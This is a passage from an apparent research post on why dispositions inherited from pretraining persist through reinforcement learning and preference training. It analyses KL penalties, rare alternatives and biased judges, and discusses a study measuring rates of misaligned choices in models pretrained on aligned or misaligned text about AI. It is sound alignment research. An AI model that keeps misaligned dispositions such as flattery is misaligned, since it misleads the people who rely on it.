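| Gemma-3-1B, both operations separately | 0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 full sequences | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 full sequences | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The first three models performed each operation almost perfectly on its own. Gemma was the only one that improved without examples of full sequences, because it could already solve a few training problems before reinforcement learning. Its training logs contain at least one success in 64 attempts on 6 of the 2,000 problems. So the prior can prevent an improvement that the reward clearly favours, but a few initial successes can be enough to make that improvement possible.

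Reinforcement learning also led the models to solve problems that the starting models had not solved in 64 attempts. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 18 to 48 percent for Qwen3 in the version with 100 full sequences, and from 53 to 97 percent for Qwen2.5 with 300 sequences.

The wider evidence is mixed. Qu cites a study by Yue and colleagues in which base models often matched their trained versions when given enough attempts, which suggests that training mostly made existing solutions more likely. But Yuan and colleagues taught models separate skills and found that reinforcement learning could combine them in ways the models hadn't seen. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints and also found gains when the models were given many attempts, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning tended to narrow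 the range of outputs. The starting model therefore affects which solutions training can easily find, but it doesn't set a fixed limit.

These experiments are about skills. A disposition such as flattery or frankness may not require any skill the model lacks, so alternatives to it may be much easier to sample.

### Whether shared parameters leave the choice alone

Leal compared neural networks with a table of probabilities only in Kuhn poker, where one type of network selected nearly the same equilibria as the table. This is the best direct support for the assumption, but those networks had fewer than a thousand parameters.

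Shenfeld and colleagues provide less direct evidence from larger models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, rewarding only success and using no KL penalty. To find out why reinforcement learning stayed close to the original model, they compared four training objectives on chemistry questions. Two used the model's own samples and two used fixed examples, and only one objective in each pair learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own samples reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller KL divergence from the original model. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

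Their theory explains why this might happen. If rewards are 0 or 1, keeping only the correct samples produces the policy closest to the original among all policies that are always correct. This policy is the original model restricted to correct answers, with their relative odds unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy gradient converges to the nearest optimal policy the network can represent if the set of policies it can represent is convex. They give exponential families as an example, but a mixture of two members of such a family is usually not a member, so these families are generally not convex. There is also no reason to expect the set of policies a neural network can represent to be convex.

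The theorem seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues' result, but the two analyses model training differently. Shenfeld and colleagues model it as alternating between two projections, one onto the optimal policies and one back onto the policies the network can represent. Sinha and colleagues follow the gradient of the logits, which favours the more common of two equally good answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to convergence on images of handwritten digits, where any label with the same parity as the digit counted as correct. Reinforcement learning preserved performance on an earlier task better than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels did. But supervised training on the correct labels with the smallest KL divergence from the original network preserved it even better. Reinforcement learning therefore moved towards the nearest solution without reaching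 it.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found a much larger departure from the prior odds. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and worked solutions from three datasets, each with a recognizable format. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 were written as code, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 were in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, regardless of format. In almost every case, a single format came to dominate the models' outputs, often within the first pass through the training questions.

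One small model initially wrote 62 percent of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28 percent in the TinyGSM format, but ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. If training had only discarded wrong answers, the odds of TinyGSM over OpenMathInstruct1 would have risen in proportion to its relative accuracy. To reach odds of 99 to 1, TinyGSM solutions would have had to be correct about 219 times as often as OpenMathInstruct1 solutions.

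A small but lasting difference in accuracy explains the takeover better. Suppose each format is one option whose reward is its accuracy. An advantage of one percentage point then multiplies a format's odds by about 22,000 at Zhao and colleagues' lower KL coefficient (0.001), but by only 2.7 at their higher one (0.01). This fits their observation that the higher coefficient preserved some solutions in ordinary language in a model trained on all three formats.

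The required reward advantage depends on the form of the penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a condition for collapse under the forward KL penalty. A reward advantage of 72 times the penalty weight is enough to raise a strategy from 28 percent to 99 percent under that penalty. With two strategies and the ordinary KL penalty, 5.5 times is enough.

Two of Zhao and colleagues' results can't be explained by the initial odds and rewards alone. When they doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the proportions of the formats before reinforcement learning stayed similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 became dominant during reinforcement learning. The final model was also less accurate than the one in which TinyGSM became dominant. And a model with 1 billion parameters came to prefer ordinary language, although this was initially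 its least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM. Models with similar initial odds can thus respond differently to training because their parameters differ in ways that the odds don't measure.

### Four other explanations

An inherited disposition could also persist for four reasons that don't involve a tie:

- Training stops too early, or a strong penalty holds the policy back.
- The alternatives are too rare for training to sample.
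- The judge has inherited a similar bias from its own pretraining.
- The preference data never cover the situations in which the disposition appears.

A two-response example shows how to test for early stopping or a strong penalty. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the inherited disposition, and the judge prefers the alternative 52 percent of the time, an edge of g = 0.02. After T multiplicative steps of size η, with a fixed reference equal to the starting model, the log-odds have moved towards the alternative by

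(g/τ)(1 − (1 − ητ)^T).

In a short run this is close to ηTg, so τ hardly matters. In a long run it approaches g/τ, so further training hardly matters. With η = 0.1, the final odds in favour of the inherited disposition are:

| Training length | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 10,000 steps | 6.0 | 0.74 |

The preference reverses only when the penalty is weak and training is long. An experimenter who changed just one of these could mistake the result for a tie. In an exact tie, all four entries would be 9.

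Rare alternatives behave differently because the model has to sample one before training can reward it. If an alternative has a probability of one in 100,000, a run that draws 64 responses to each of 1,000 prompts has about a 47 percent chance of producing it at least once. Until the model samples it, lowering τ or strengthening the judge's preference doesn't help. Longer training may cause a sudden change once the alternative appears. Training directly on examples of the alternative avoids the problem, as Qu's examples of full sequences did.

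If the judge has the same bias as the policy, lowering τ or training longer strengthens the inherited disposition. Replacing the judge with one built on another base model could weaken or reverse the disposition. New preference data help only to the extent that the judge learns from them.

The last explanation resembles a tie, because any answer to a prompt that training doesn't cover is compatible with equilibrium. If a model stored its answer to each prompt separately, neither longer training nor a lower τ would change its answers to uncovered prompts. But in a neural network, training on other prompts can change them.

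Training with a reference model that differs from the starting model can distinguish a true tie from a prompt that training did not cover. The KL penalty applies only to training prompts, where it moves tied responses towards the reference odds. On other prompts, the model's answer depends on where it started and on what carries over from the training prompts.

These are the predictions for a fixed reference and multiplicative updates:

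| Explanation | Lower τ | Longer training | Stronger preference for the alternative | New base model for the judge | Reference differs from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True tie | No change | No change | Alternative gains | No change if the new judge is also indifferent | Follows the reference |
| Strong penalty | Alternative gains | Little change | Alternative gains | Little change if the judges agree | Follows the reference |
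| Early stopping | Little change | Alternative gains | Alternative gains | Little change if the judges agree | Stays near the starting model |
| Alternative too rare | No change | No change, then possibly a sudden one | No change | No change | Stays near the starting model |
| Biased judge | Inherited disposition gains | Inherited disposition gains | Depends on whether the judge learns it | Can weaken or reverse it | Follows the judge if τ is small |
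| Uncovered situations | Only indirect effects | Only indirect effects | Only indirect effects, unless new prompts cover them | Only indirect effects | Stays near the starting model |

When training covers the prompts and samples the alternatives, the prior odds should survive both a vanishing τ and much longer training only if the dispositions are truly tied. Their survival also depends on the kind of update, because unpenalized policy gradients would make the more common of two tied dispositions even more common.

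### Which explanations the findings exclude

Tice and colleagues' results rule out some explanations for the differences between their models. Rarity isn't a plausible explanation, because each question presented both actions and every model's rate of misaligned choices before post-training was between 0.9 and 73.5 percent. DPO also didn't need to sample the alternatives, because the pairs supplied both responses. Bias in the judge can't explain the differences either, because all the models trained on the same pairs.

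Their results also don't fit a simple version of equilibrium selection. If post-training only reweighted each model according to the same preferences and with the same penalty, it would multiply the odds of a misaligned choice on a given question by the same factor in every model. Converting the overall rates before and after post-training into odds gives very different factors:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Factor by which the odds of a misaligned choice changed |
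|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.86 |
| Mostly removed | 1.02 |
| Misaligned examples throughout | 0.35 |
| Aligned examples throughout | 1.40 |
| Misaligned examples at the very end | 0.33 |
| Aligned examples at the very end | 18.5 |

These factors come from averages over thousands of questions, so they needn't match exactly even if the factor is the same on each question. But a spread from 0.33 to 18.5, with changes in both directions, would require effects that varied greatly between questions. Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler explanation, because all the models learned to imitate the same conversations, which would bring very different starting points closer together. We don't know what odds the reference models had when preference training began, because we have no measurements between fine-tuning and DPO.

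The uncovered-situations explanation better fits the experiment by Tice and colleagues, because the safety data didn't match the test questions. They attribute the slight worsening of the aligned model to this mismatch. A tie could still contribute, but the data can't show whether a judge would have been indifferent in situations it never evaluated.

Early stopping is a less likely explanation for the stances in Bhatia and colleagues' study. During PPO training on a standard preference dataset, support on abortion, immigration and climate change came close to its highest level after about 21 percent of the steps. A stance counted as close once it was within the margin of error of its peak, so this measure could miss a slow drift. When the preference pairs did contain opposite stances, PPO moved the model further under a weaker KL penalty, as the strong-penalty explanation predicts. There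 was no true tie in that test, because the researchers deliberately gave the judge a preference.

Christian and colleagues found differences between reward models that narrowed with more training but often didn't disappear, so biased judges are a real possibility. But because they didn't train policies with those reward models, their results don't show how much of a finished model's disposition comes from the judge and how much from the policy's own pretraining.

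Shenfeld and colleagues' results show that a model can stay close to its starting point without an explicit penalty. In the digit experiment, they trained the models to convergence, so early stopping can't explain this closeness. It could still explain the closeness of their language models, because they say full convergence takes too much compute to reach easily.

In Leal's Kuhn poker test, the outcome followed the reference and not the starting policy. A similar experiment could separate these explanations in a language model. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so a researcher could start from the model pretrained on aligned examples and use the one with ordinary pretraining as the reference, then reverse the roles. Both should first go through the same supervised fine-tuning. The preference data would need to include the situations in the test, with judgments split evenly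 between the two actions. If selection among ties explains the dispositions, the final odds in each run should approach those of its reference model and stay there as the researcher lowers τ and extends training.
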